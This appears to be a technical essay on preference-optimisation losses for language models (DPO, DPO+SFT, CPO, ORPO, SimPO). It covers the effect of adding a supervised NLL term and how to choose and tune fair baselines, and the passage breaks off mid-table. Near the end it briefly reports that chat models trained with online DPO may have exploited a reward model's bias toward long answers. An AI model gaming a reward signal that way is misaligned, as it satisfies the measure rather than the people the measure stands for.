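| CPO | No | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\ell_w-\ell_l)\big)-\lambda\,\ell_w$ | 50.13 | 36.13 |
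| ORPO | No | $-\ell_w/n_w-\lambda\log\sigma(o_w-o_l)$ | 2.53 | 1.83 |
| SimPO | No | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_w/n_w-\beta\,\ell_l/n_l-\gamma\big)$ | 0.31 | 0.31 |

(The settings are β = 0.1 for the first four methods, α = 1 for DPO+SFT, λ = 5 for DPO-Positive, λ = 1 for CPO, λ = 0.1 for ORPO, and β = 2 with γ = 1 for SimPO. Only the comparison within a row means anything.)

DPO-Positive, from the *Smaug* paper, subtracts a penalty inside the sigmoid instead of adding an NLL term. The penalty applies only when the chosen answer has become less likely than under the reference model. In outcome B the penalty is zero, so the loss equals DPO's. In outcome A the chosen log-ratio is −10, and with λ = 5 the loss rises to 3.24, compared with 0.69 at the start of training. The penalty therefore discourages the chosen answer's probability from falling below its original value, whereas the NLL term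 in DPO+SFT keeps pushing that probability up.

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) developed the first of the reference-free losses, contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), for machine translation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They replace the reference model with a uniform distribution, whose terms cancel, so they need only one model in memory. They prove that the resulting preference term is an upper bound, up to a constant, on a DPO loss with an ideal reference that matches the distribution of preferred answers. The NLL term comes from a constraint that the trained model stay close to that distribution. Their version sums the NLL and gives it a weight of 1, which is why the CPO totals are so large.

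Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, trained a 350-million-parameter model on chosen answers alone and found that the rejected answers became more likely too. Their odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) therefore adds a mild preference term to ordinary SFT, in a single stage that needs no prior SFT model. In the table, $o$ is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, of the answer's average token probability $p=e^{\ell/n}$. *RainbowPO* (2024) notes that ORPO resembles CPO and lists length normalisation and the odds ratio as the differences. The weight λ in ORPO multiplies the preference term, whereas α in DPO+SFT multiplies the supervised one. Hong and colleagues used λ values from 0.1 to 0.25 for their larger models. At λ = 0.1, nearly all of the loss in the example is NLL.

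SimPO uses neither a reference model nor a supervised term. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) designed its training objective to match the average log-probability that roughly governs generation. They found that after DPO, only about half of the training pairs had a chosen answer with a higher average log-probability than the rejected one. SimPO compares these averages directly and includes a target margin γ between them. Both averages are 0.7 lower in outcome A than in B, so SimPO assigns the two outcomes the same loss, as DPO does. Removing the reference model therefore does nothing by itself to prevent displacement. Meng and colleagues credit a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of language models for keeping the SimPO-trained model close to its starting point.

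The abbreviation "RPO" has been used for three different methods. Regularized Preference Optimization is a DPO+SFT loss with a summed NLL and a theoretical justification. Pang and colleagues use "Iterative RPO" for Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, which averages the NLL and repeats the procedure on newly sampled answers. NVIDIA has used "RPO" for Reward-aware Preference Optimization, a different loss that accounts for how much better one answer is than the other. A results table with a row labelled "RPO" should therefore include the formula.

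### The supervised term as caution about unknown rewards

In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) give a theoretical reason why a supervised term should help. Comparisons provide information about the rewards of answers like those in the data but little about the rewards of others, so training can move a model towards answers whose rewards are overestimated.

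They illustrate this with one prompt and three answers, *a*, *b* and *c*, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which *a* beat *b*. The DPO loss simplifies to $\log\big(1+(\pi(b)/\pi(a))^\beta\big)$, which is zero whenever $\pi(b)=0$ and $\pi(a)$ is positive. A model that splits its probability equally between *a* and *c* therefore minimises the loss, although *c* is the worst answer. Adding $-\log\pi(a)$ to the loss leaves a single optimum, where the model always answers *a*.

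The general argument imagines an adversary who picks the reward function once the model is fixed. The adversary wants the model to score badly relative to some baseline answers but pays for contradicting the recorded preferences. Nothing stops the adversary from assigning *c* a low reward, since no comparison mentions it, whereas ranking *a* below *b* is expensive. A model that does well against this adversary must get its advantage from answers that the data support. Liu and colleagues write the problem as

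$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{base}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r)\Big\}$$

where $y$ comes from the model, $y_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline answer, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the preference pairs, and η sets the strength of the adversary (it is not a learning rate).

Three steps turn this into a usable loss:

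1. Swap the maximum and the minimum. The inner problem is then to find the best model for a given reward with a KL penalty, which is the RLHF objective that DPO starts from.
2. Insert the known solution. The value of the inner problem is $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the reward function must now minimise $\eta\,\mathbb{E}[\beta\log Z(x)-r(x,y_{\text{base}})]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r)$.
3. Write the reward in terms of its optimal model, as in the derivation of DPO. The $\log Z$ terms cancel, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes the DPO loss, and what remains is $-\eta\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{base}}\mid x)$ plus a constant.

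If the baseline answers are the chosen ones, the result is DPO plus a summed NLL term with weight ηβ. The adversary therefore reduces to this supervised term.

The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. It also assumes that the true reward is bounded and belongs to the set of reward functions under consideration, and that this set isn't too complex. The dataset needs to cover only the answers of the policy that the trained model is supposed to match. To swap the maximum and minimum, Liu and colleagues also need the set of reward functions to be compact and to satisfy a weak form of convexity. Under these assumptions, the shortfall against any covered policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of preference pairs.

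Linear reward models can meet the convexity condition, but there is no general reason why the rewards implied by a transformer's weights should, and gradient descent on such a network need not find the exact minimum that the theorem assumes. The theory is also little help in choosing α. Its bound uses η and β that are both proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, up to a slowly growing factor, so the weight ηβ should fall roughly tenfold when the dataset grows tenfold, whereas practitioners generally pick a constant. I read the proof as an explanation of how imitation can guard against unsupported rewards, but experiments are needed to measure the size of the benefit.

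### Experiments with and without the term

Pang and colleagues ran the clearest ablation, with Llama-2-70B-Chat as the starting model. For each training problem in GSM8K they sampled 30 worked solutions, paired solutions that reached the correct final answer with ones that didn't, and kept about 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They did the same for MATH and for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Later rounds sampled new pairs from the updated model, but the first round compares several methods on one fixed set of pairs. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

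| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT-on-chosen | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT-on-chosen, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO+SFT, α = 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

On GSM8K, adding the supervised NLL term to DPO improves the score by 11.3 points. DPO+SFT also beats SFT-on-chosen by 7.9 points, so both terms contribute. The log-probabilities fit the displacement account. Plain DPO made the chosen solutions less likely, especially after an SFT stage, while DPO with the NLL term made them more likely. SFT alone raised the log-probabilities of the rejected solutions almost as much as those of the chosen ones.

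On MATH, by contrast, DPO+SFT beats plain DPO by 5.3 points but SFT-on-chosen by only 0.9. The second difference is about 45 questions out of 5,000 and could well be chance. A paper that reported only the DPO baseline would have credited the combined loss with a gain that supervised training alone almost matches. On ARC-Challenge, the supervised term's advantage over SFT-then-DPO is 1.3 points on 1,172 questions, which is also too small to be conclusive.

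The comparison may be uneven, because Pang and colleagues tried four values of α and four of β for their method but don't describe a separate search for plain DPO. I doubt tuning DPO would close an 11-point gap on GSM8K, but it could easily change the smaller gaps. They also caution that their answers came mostly from the model being trained (for GSM8K they added the human-written solutions to the chosen set), so both answers in a pair usually started out reasonably likely under that model. They say it is unclear whether the supervised term is necessary when other models wrote the answers.

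The translation experiments by Xu and colleagues bear on that doubt, because their chosen answers came from a mixture of GPT-4, human translators and the model itself. Starting from a 13-billion-parameter translation model, they trained with DPO, with DPO plus the NLL term, and with CPO. An automatic quality metric, XCOMET, gave these scores:

| Training | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
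| None (starting model) | 86.74 | 92.76 |
| SFT-on-chosen | 88.40 | 92.54 |
| DPO | 86.58 | 92.25 |
| DPO plus NLL | 89.05 | 93.53 |
| CPO | 89.11 | 94.05 |

CPO scores 2.53 points higher than DPO for translation into English, and adding the NLL term to DPO closes 2.47 points of that gap. For translation out of English, it closes 1.28 of 1.80 points. Most of CPO's quality advantage therefore comes from the supervised term, although CPO needs half the memory. The same metric helped to select the preferred translations, but SFT and DPO on the same data lowered the score for translation out of English, so training on data selected partly with a metric doesn't automatically raise the score on that metric.

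For general chat, the benefit looks smaller. Liu and colleagues added the term to the DPO recipes of two open 7-billion-parameter chat models, Zephyr-beta and Zephyr-gemma. GPT-4 preferred the model trained with the term to the DPO model in 56% and 54% of 150 comparisons, differences that could be due to chance. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled score for Zephyr-beta was 23.28 with the term and 21.15 without it. For Zephyr-gemma, the scores were 15.51 and 15.36. Their largest gain was again in mathematics. With the NLL averaged over tokens and a weight of 0.2, GSM8K accuracy was 49.9%, against 45.3% for DPO. On a Python programming test, the two methods tied at 54.2%.

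This pattern agrees with the earlier account of displacement, which does more harm in mathematics than in open-ended chat.

### When the term makes a model worse

"Chosen" only means that an answer beat one particular alternative. If both answers were poor, the supervised term still trains the model to produce the better one. Xu and colleagues similarly criticise SFT in general for capping quality at the level of the training data. They limited the problem in their own loss by choosing the best of three fairly strong translations, which isn't possible with a dataset of weak answers.

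The NLL term can even undo a correct preference update. In the earlier example, three kinds of answer make up 50%, 40% and 10% of the chosen answers, and DPO's optimal model produces them 28%, 71% and 1% of the time. If each answer is a single token and α = 1, adding the term moves the optimum to about 49%, 48% and 3%. The model then keeps only about 40% of DPO's improvement in Bradley-Terry reward. As α grows, the optimum approaches the distribution of chosen answers, which is what SFT would produce.

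A small weight reduces this pull, but the weight has to be tuned. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* tried five values between 0.01 and 0.5 and got the best AlpacaEval 2 score at 0.03, far below the value of 1 that Pang and colleagues chose for mathematics. The two settings aren't directly comparable, since the models and data differ, but using α = 1 for chat would have produced a poor DPO+SFT baseline. The best α also depends on β and on answer length, because the gradient depends on the ratio $\alpha/(n_w\beta s)$. Halving β doubles the relative strength of the supervised term at the start of training, so a search over β with α held fixed also changes that strength.

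On GSM8K, the supervised term still helped after an SFT stage. Pang and colleagues got 60.3% when they ran DPO after SFT on the chosen responses, and 73.1% with the combined loss. The combined loss scored 73.1% with or without a prior SFT stage, so if anything the separate stage was redundant. But Gorbatovski and colleagues found that ORPO did better without its SFT term when a separate SFT stage came first.

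To learn what a supervised term does, one has to add it to a loss and change nothing else. Comparisons between whole methods don't isolate its effect. Meng and colleagues trained the same Mistral 7B SFT model with different methods and reported length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores of 21.5 for SimPO, 15.1 for DPO, 14.7 for ORPO and 9.8 for CPO. ORPO and CPO, the two with a supervised term, scored lowest, but they differ from the others in several other respects. With an instruction-tuned Mistral model, CPO had the highest Arena-Hard score of the ten methods tested.

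### The term in published recipes and training libraries

Meta's recipe for Llama 3 made the term widely known. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), after SFT, Meta ran DPO with an added NLL term of weight 0.2 on the chosen answers, citing Pang and colleagues. The term was meant to preserve the desired output format and keep the probability of the chosen answers from falling. Meta also removed formatting tokens from the DPO loss, because they appear in both answers and the loss would raise and lower their probability at the same time. Since Meta made both changes, Llama 3's quality is weak evidence about the effect of either one.

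Recent recipes differ. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that evaluates other models' answers by writing a critique and then a judgement. Its developers tried DPO+SFT with α = 0.5 and α = 1, and used 1. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on two models after SFT, with β = 0.5 and summed log-probabilities, and lists no NLL weight among the training settings. A β of 0.5 is fairly large and by itself keeps the model nearer to the reference. These examples are too few to show which practice is more common, but they show that a "standard DPO" baseline could reasonably mean DPO with or without the supervised term.

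Answers in the LLM-jp-4 pairs can run to 64,000 tokens, and that length would weaken a token-averaged NLL term relative to DPO. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, DPO's initial push on a 10,000-token chosen answer would be 0.25, while the supervised push would be 0.0001, or 2,500 times smaller. A weight that worked on short mathematics solutions would therefore have almost no effect on long chains of reasoning.

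Two widely used open training libraries added the supervised term as an option in their DPO trainers in 2024. The weight was called `rpo_alpha` in Hugging Face's TRL and `nll_loss_coef` in OpenRLHF. *Atla Selene Mini* also calls its weight "RPO α", although its loss is the one from Pang and colleagues. Both libraries left the term off by default, so running their DPO trainers with default settings gave plain DPO. Names, defaults and averaging can change between versions. Averaging over all the tokens in a batch gives long answers more influence than averaging each answer separately. The safest approach is to compute the loss on one short pair by hand, compare it with the library's output, and report the formula, weight and library version together.

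## Choosing the baselines that a claim needs

When a new method scores higher than DPO, the new part of its loss is only one possible reason. The gain might also come from imitating good answers, from an SFT stage that the DPO run lacked, or from an NLL term that anyone could have added to DPO. Each of these explanations implies that a simpler method would score about as well, and training that method tests the explanation. A good comparison therefore includes a baseline for each serious rival explanation.

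| Baseline | Rival explanation | What follows if the new method doesn't beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, with no further training | Training achieved nothing, or helped on one test and hurt on others | There is no improvement to explain |
| SFT-on-chosen | Imitating the chosen answers produced the gain | The rejected answers contributed nothing useful |
| SFT-then-DPO, tuned | Ordinary preference training would have done as well | The new loss is no better than the standard one |
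| DPO+SFT, tuned | The supervised term produced the gain | The rest of the new loss adds nothing |
| New method without its new component | Some other part of the recipe produced the gain | The new component adds nothing |

### How a headline gain shrinks

Suppose a paper introduces a loss that combines the DPO loss, an NLL term on the chosen answers, and a new rule that weights some pairs more than others. The paper reports accuracy on a mathematics test. All the numbers in this example are invented.

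| Model | Accuracy (%) | Lead of the new method (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40 | 12 |
| SFT-on-chosen | 46 | 6 |
| SFT-then-DPO | 49 | 3 |
| DPO+SFT | 51.5 | 0.5 |
| New method | 52 | |

An abstract could truthfully report a 12-point improvement over the starting model or a 3-point improvement over DPO. But only the half-point improvement over DPO+SFT is evidence for the weighting rule, and on a test of 1,000 questions that is five questions. Switching off the weighting rule leaves exactly DPO+SFT, so one run serves as both of the last two baselines. If the loss also normalised for length, for example, the two baselines would need separate runs.

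Each row of the table rules out one explanation. The differences between rows are 6 points for imitation, 3 for the rejected answers, 2.5 for the NLL term and 0.5 for the weighting rule, but they don't measure each ingredient's separate contribution, because an ingredient's effect depends on what it is added to. In the GSM8K results of Pang and colleagues, the DPO loss added 6.2 points on its own and 7.9 points when added to a supervised loss. Running DPO as a separate stage after SFT lost 4.9 points.

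### The starting model

The starting model only needs to be evaluated, and leaving it out can hide a failure to improve on it. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had already gone through SFT, training separately on each of five open preference datasets. The starting model averaged 50.09 over 14 benchmarks, and the five DPO models averaged between 50.16 and 53.96, so the weakest gained only 0.07 points.

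The dataset with the lowest of those averages consists of programming pairs. Training on it raised the score on HumanEval, a Python programming test, from 57.9 to 70.7, but lowered the score on ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1. Two preference losses compared on this dataset might differ by several points on science questions even though both made the model much worse at them. Readers could see that decline only if the comparison included the starting model's scores.

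DPO can leave a model worse than it was after SFT alone. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind CPO, trained a 34-billion-parameter code model on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The model solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT and none after DPO, when much of its output was meaningless code. A new method that solved 10% would beat DPO by ten percentage points but still do worse than the SFT model.

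### Whether the rejected answers matter

SFT-on-chosen trains only on the preferred answer in each pair. If it scores as well as a preference method, the rejected answers and the loss built around them were unnecessary. In earlier work, Rafailov and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the chosen summaries hardly improved their summarisation model, but when Pang and colleagues fine-tuned on the chosen answers for MATH, the result came within a point of the best method they tried.

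Pan and colleagues give a theoretical case in which DPO turns into SFT. The chosen answers stay fixed, while the model under training writes a fresh rejected answer at every step. With a small β, every pair has a weight close to one half, and the average gradient of the loss is approximately

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_l\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

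The second term is zero because averaging $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the model's own answers gives the gradient of their total probability, which is always 1. This leaves the SFT gradient multiplied by β/2. The next term in the expansion, of size β²/4, pulls the model weakly towards the reference model.

With a fixed dataset, this cancellation holds only at the first step, and only if the rejected answers came from the starting model. After that, the model has changed and the old rejected answers no longer represent its outputs. The result still matters for choosing baselines, because a method that holds strong chosen answers fixed and keeps regenerating the rejected ones contains something close to a supervised term, even if none appears in its formula.

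To test the theory, Pan and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that has had SFT but no preference training. They collected several answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, ranked them with a large reward model, and used the best as the chosen answer. The starting model scored 12.7 on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2. SFT on the chosen answers raised this to 35.8, and DPO with fresh rejected answers raised it to 37.6. On GSM8K the two methods were 0.2 points apart. These results are averages over three runs.

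Their other experiments include ordinary offline DPO on the same chosen answers. Offline DPO scored between 33.6 and 36.5 on AlpacaEval 2, depending on which rejected answers went into the pairs, and SFT-on-chosen falls within that range. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit formatting instructions, SFT-on-chosen scored 74.1 and offline DPO scored between 76.0 and 77.4. So imitating the chosen answers can account for the whole gain on AlpacaEval 2 here, though perhaps not for the IFEval result.

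Pan and colleagues also varied the quality of the chosen and rejected answers. When the rejected answer was the worst one, improving the chosen answer from the second-lowest tier to the highest raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. This also widened the quality gap between the two answers, so they built more datasets to separate the effects. Better chosen answers raised the score by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was roughly constant, while a wider gap raised it by 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen answers were identical.

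Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) report the opposite case in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better, so even the chosen answers were weak, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. SFT on the chosen answers cut its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same pairs raised the average slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5, because it also used the rejected answers.

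A toy experiment by the same team shows how this can happen. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model put 5.9 bold section headings into an average answer, and the aim was to make it write more. The training answers all had fewer headings than that:

| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.9 |
| SFT-on-chosen | 3 headings | | 4.4 |
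| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO, reversed | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO, no difference | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT pulled the model towards three headings. DPO picked up the direction of the difference, more headings rather than fewer, and followed it far past anything in the data, until nearly every word was a heading. (This is also a fair warning about what DPO does with a superficial difference between chosen and rejected answers.)

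The last two rows are controls that deserve wider use. If a method gains as much from reversed pairs as from correct ones, the preferences cannot be the cause. In a more realistic version of the experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its average rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. SFT on the model's own answers gave 62.7. These differences are small, but they are in the directions that the hypothesis predicts.

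Geng and colleagues also prove, for logistic regression, that the difference between a better and a worse teacher can improve a student that already outperforms both. That difference points towards the truth, however poor the teachers are. The student improves unless the teachers' remaining errors reinforce its own, which is unlikely when the model has many dimensions. A language model is much more complicated, so the proof mainly shows that the effect needs no special mechanism.

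The two papers largely agree about SFT and disagree mainly about DPO. In a larger experiment, Geng and colleagues also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and found that SFT helped only when a stronger model had written the answers. The chosen answers that Pan and colleagues used were mostly that good. For DPO, Geng and colleagues report that better chosen answers hardly help once they reach the level of the model being trained. Pairing answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The official Tülu 3 preference data, whose answers came from much larger models and whose labels came from GPT-4o, gave 63.0.

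This disagreement probably comes partly from the choice of tests. Pan and colleagues found gains of 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, but the same change added only 0.7 to 3.1 points on their other benchmarks. An average over 11 tests would dilute an effect concentrated in chat. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, had earlier given more weight to the pairs, finding that accurate preferences mattered more than the quality of the answers.

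We can't tell from theory whether SFT-on-chosen will be a strong baseline, so the comparison has to include it. Beating it is an achievement when the chosen answers are better than the model's own, because SFT-on-chosen may then match DPO, but it is easy when they are worse, because training on them damages the model. A method that averaged 60 on the filtered UltraFeedback pairs would beat SFT-on-chosen by almost 4 points and still leave the model almost 4 points worse than before training.

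### A small-model study where the two losses nearly coincide

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, compared SFT, DPO and SFT-then-DPO on GPT-2 (124 million parameters). The task was to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. The correct label was the chosen answer, and the wrong label was the rejected one.

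| Training | Best accuracy on development questions (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87 |
| DPO only | 89.46 |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77 |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05 |

SFT-then-DPO gives the best result, but it beats SFT by only 0.18 points, with one run of each. Feng and Yang do not treat the differences as statistically significant. They also used the same model to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. DPO improved a measure of overlap with the original text by at most 0.28 points, the same as the standard deviation of the SFT model's score across random seeds.

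The Quora task could not have shown much benefit from rejected answers, because with only two labels, knowing the right one also identifies the wrong one. Let $z$ be the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong label. Since the two probabilities sum to 1, the SFT loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$. The paper's DPO formula has no reference model, so its loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta z)$. Both losses fall as $z$ grows, and they differ only in the factor $\beta$. Adding a reference model would shift $z$ by a constant for each question. The near-tie is therefore expected, and it is weak evidence about how the methods compare on preference pairs made of long answers.

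### Which version of DPO to beat

Results from two versions of DPO can differ by more than the gain claimed for a new loss. For example, Xu and colleagues ran DPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired answers labelled for helpfulness and safety, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had been fine-tuned on general instructions. A separate evaluation model classified 55.4% of the trained model's answers as safe. When they fine-tuned the model on safe answers from SafeRLHF before running DPO, the figure was 71.8%.

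A new method whose recipe included that SFT stage would have a 16-point head start over a DPO baseline without it. The stage doesn't always help (on GSM8K it lowered DPO's score slightly), so the fair baseline is DPO with or without the stage, whichever does better after tuning. The next section covers how much tuning that takes.

If a new loss includes an NLL term on the chosen answers, its DPO baseline needs one too, with a weight tuned separately. Otherwise, readers can't tell how much of any gain comes from the new idea and how much from the supervised term, which has been publicly available since 2024. CPO is the clearest example, since the supervised term accounted for most of its lead over DPO in translation quality.

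The same reasoning covers anything else that a new method borrows. If it divides log-probabilities by length, the baseline should be a DPO variant that does so too. If it discards doubtful pairs, the DPO baseline should use the same filtered pairs. Filtering can matter more than the loss. Using plain DPO throughout, Xu and colleagues raised the safety rate from 71.8% to 80.8% by removing, after the SFT stage, the pairs in which both answers were unsafe. Also removing the pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%, although helpfulness then fell sharply.

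Improvements from filtering the data can also be mistaken for the effect of a better loss, because many public preference pairs look doubtful. Djuhera and colleagues scored the answers in their five datasets with a separate reward model, and in four of the datasets the scores matched the recorded preference for only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of the mismatches will be the reward model's own mistakes. Even so, a method that drops or down-weights the mismatched pairs could improve on DPO through that step alone.

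If a paper claims only that a new loss without an NLL term beats plain DPO, a tuned DPO run is enough of a baseline. But if it claims that the loss prevents likelihood displacement or is the best offline method, it should include DPO+SFT, which is the simplest known remedy for displacement and takes one extra line of code.

The last row of the table of baselines, the new method without its new component, is usually called an ablation. It is most informative when the method changes several things. Suppose a loss adds a margin and a weighting rule to DPO+SFT, and three runs remove the margin, the weighting rule and both. If removing either one leaves the score unchanged but removing both lowers it by two points, then either component gives the full gain and the method needs only one of them. Removing them only one at a time would have suggested that neither matters.

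### When the claim needs an online baseline

A paper can compare only offline methods if its claim is also limited to offline methods. A paper that claims only to beat DPO on fixed pairs, for example, does not need a PPO run. An online baseline is necessary if the paper claims to match or replace RLHF, or if its method generates answers or uses a reward model during training. It is also necessary if the paper recommends the method for tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning is an obvious alternative.

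Two studies from 2024 showed that online training was a serious alternative to DPO. In one, Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO and with PPO on each of five preference datasets, using the same labelled pairs for both. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across all their tests, with gains of 2.9 points on coding and 2.3 on safety but a loss of 2.5 on truthfulness. The choice of dataset mattered far more than the choice of method, with average scores after DPO ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 preference datasets.

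Xu and colleagues found larger differences. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. On CodeContests, PPO solved 22.4% of the problems and DPO solved none. But the CodeContests comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because PPO also had more information. It could run its own programs against test cases during training, whereas DPO had only fixed pairs of correct and incorrect programs. A score of zero also suggests that the DPO run collapsed, and the CodeContests results include no DPO run with an NLL term, which might have prevented the collapse.

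The same paper shows how easily an online baseline can mislead in the other direction. On the introductory problems of APPS, another programming dataset, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% after SFT and only 18.0% after a basic version of PPO. Normalising the advantages (PPO's estimates of how much better an answer is than expected) brought this to 38.1%. Larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and a slowly updated reference model raised it to 44.4%. Testing only the basic version would have suggested that PPO makes models worse. With a 7-billion-parameter model, even the tuned version solved slightly fewer problems than SFT, at 29.4% against 30.0%.

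A later experiment separates the effect of fresh data from that of the algorithm. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on its own answers, and varied only how often they updated the copy that wrote the answers to the latest weights. They never updated it in offline DPO, updated it after every training step in online DPO, and updated it after every 5, 10 or 100 steps in "semi-online" DPO. They trained separate models for mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and for chat, where a reward model scored them.

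| Training | Math500 (accuracy, %) | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO scores well below all the methods that refresh their answers. Online DPO and GRPO score close to each other, and each leads on some tests. Updating the copy of the model that writes the answers only once every 100 steps still gave 58.9% on Math500, a 500-question subset of MATH. On this evidence, the advantage comes mainly from training on recent answers, and the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning matters less. *Humanline* (2025) reports a similar pattern in earlier work, where PPO restricted to static data performs about as well as offline DPO,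 and online DPO closes most of the gap with PPO.

Lanchantin and colleagues used only one starting model, and they acknowledge that the chat models may have exploited the reward model's bias toward long answers. But the gap on both kinds of task is large enough that a broad claim such as "state-of-the-art alignment" is hard to defend with offline baselines alone.

They also tried adding an NLL term to online and semi-online DPO in mathematics and saw no benefit. They explain that the chosen answers did not lose much probability without it. So the matching rule still applies to an online method with an NLL term, but the matched baseline may be no stronger than plain online DPO.

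For many papers, iterative or semi-online DPO is the most practical online baseline. It needs only new answers and a way to score them, and because it keeps the DPO loss, it isolates the effect of fresh data better than PPO. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) compares a new offline method with four offline baselines and with iterative DPO. The aim stated in its title is to narrow the gap with iterative training, so the iterative DPO baseline is essential. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) makes a broader claim and so uses more kinds of baseline: offline DPO, online versions of DPO and of two related losses, and three reinforcement learning methods, including PPO and GRPO.

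### If the budget doesn't cover every row

Running so many baselines, and tuning each one, adds less computation than researchers may fear. A backward pass takes roughly twice the computation of a forward pass. If a forward pass over one answer takes 1 unit, SFT takes 3 units per example and DPO takes 8 per pair: 6 to train on two answers and 2 to score them with the reference model. DPO+SFT also takes 8, because its NLL term reuses a log-probability that DPO has already computed.

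Comparing a new DPO-like method only with DPO therefore takes 16 units per pair. Adding DPO+SFT and SFT-on-chosen brings the total to 27, about 70% more, if every method gets the same number of runs. Some rows also overlap. A search over the weight α that includes α = 0 covers plain DPO as well as DPO+SFT. If the reference model comes from SFT on the chosen answers, as in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, the starting model is already an SFT-on-chosen baseline, provided its SFT stage was long enough.

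When money is still short, the baselines should go in this order:

1. The starting model, which costs only an evaluation.
2. The new method with its new component switched off. For a loss with an NLL term this is often DPO+SFT, and no claim about the component can survive without it.
3. Tuned DPO, with or without a preceding SFT stage, whichever is better.
4. SFT-on-chosen. It moves up to third place if a stronger model wrote the chosen answers, since imitation alone may then explain most of the gain.
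5. An online method, if the claim requires one.

Other newly published losses are a lower priority than all of these baselines. Comparing against eight of them without including DPO+SFT takes more compute than running the first four baselines, and it still can't show whether the new component works. A paper that has to drop a baseline should narrow its claim accordingly. Without SFT-on-chosen, for example, it can still report that its loss beats DPO on the same pairs, but it can't attribute the gain to learning from the rejected answers.

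## Giving every method the same start, data and tuning

A results table can include every necessary baseline and still unfairly favour the new method, because researchers tend to tune their own method more thoroughly than its rivals. According to *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024), this usually happens when researchers run a grid search over the new method's hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) and compare the best result with a baseline at its default settings.

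A fair comparison tunes the settings that are part of each method, with equal effort for each, and holds everything else fixed. Giving every method identical settings doesn't make the comparison fair, because β = 0.1 has very different effects in different losses.

| Part of the experiment | Fair treatment |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint and SFT stage | Identical for every method |
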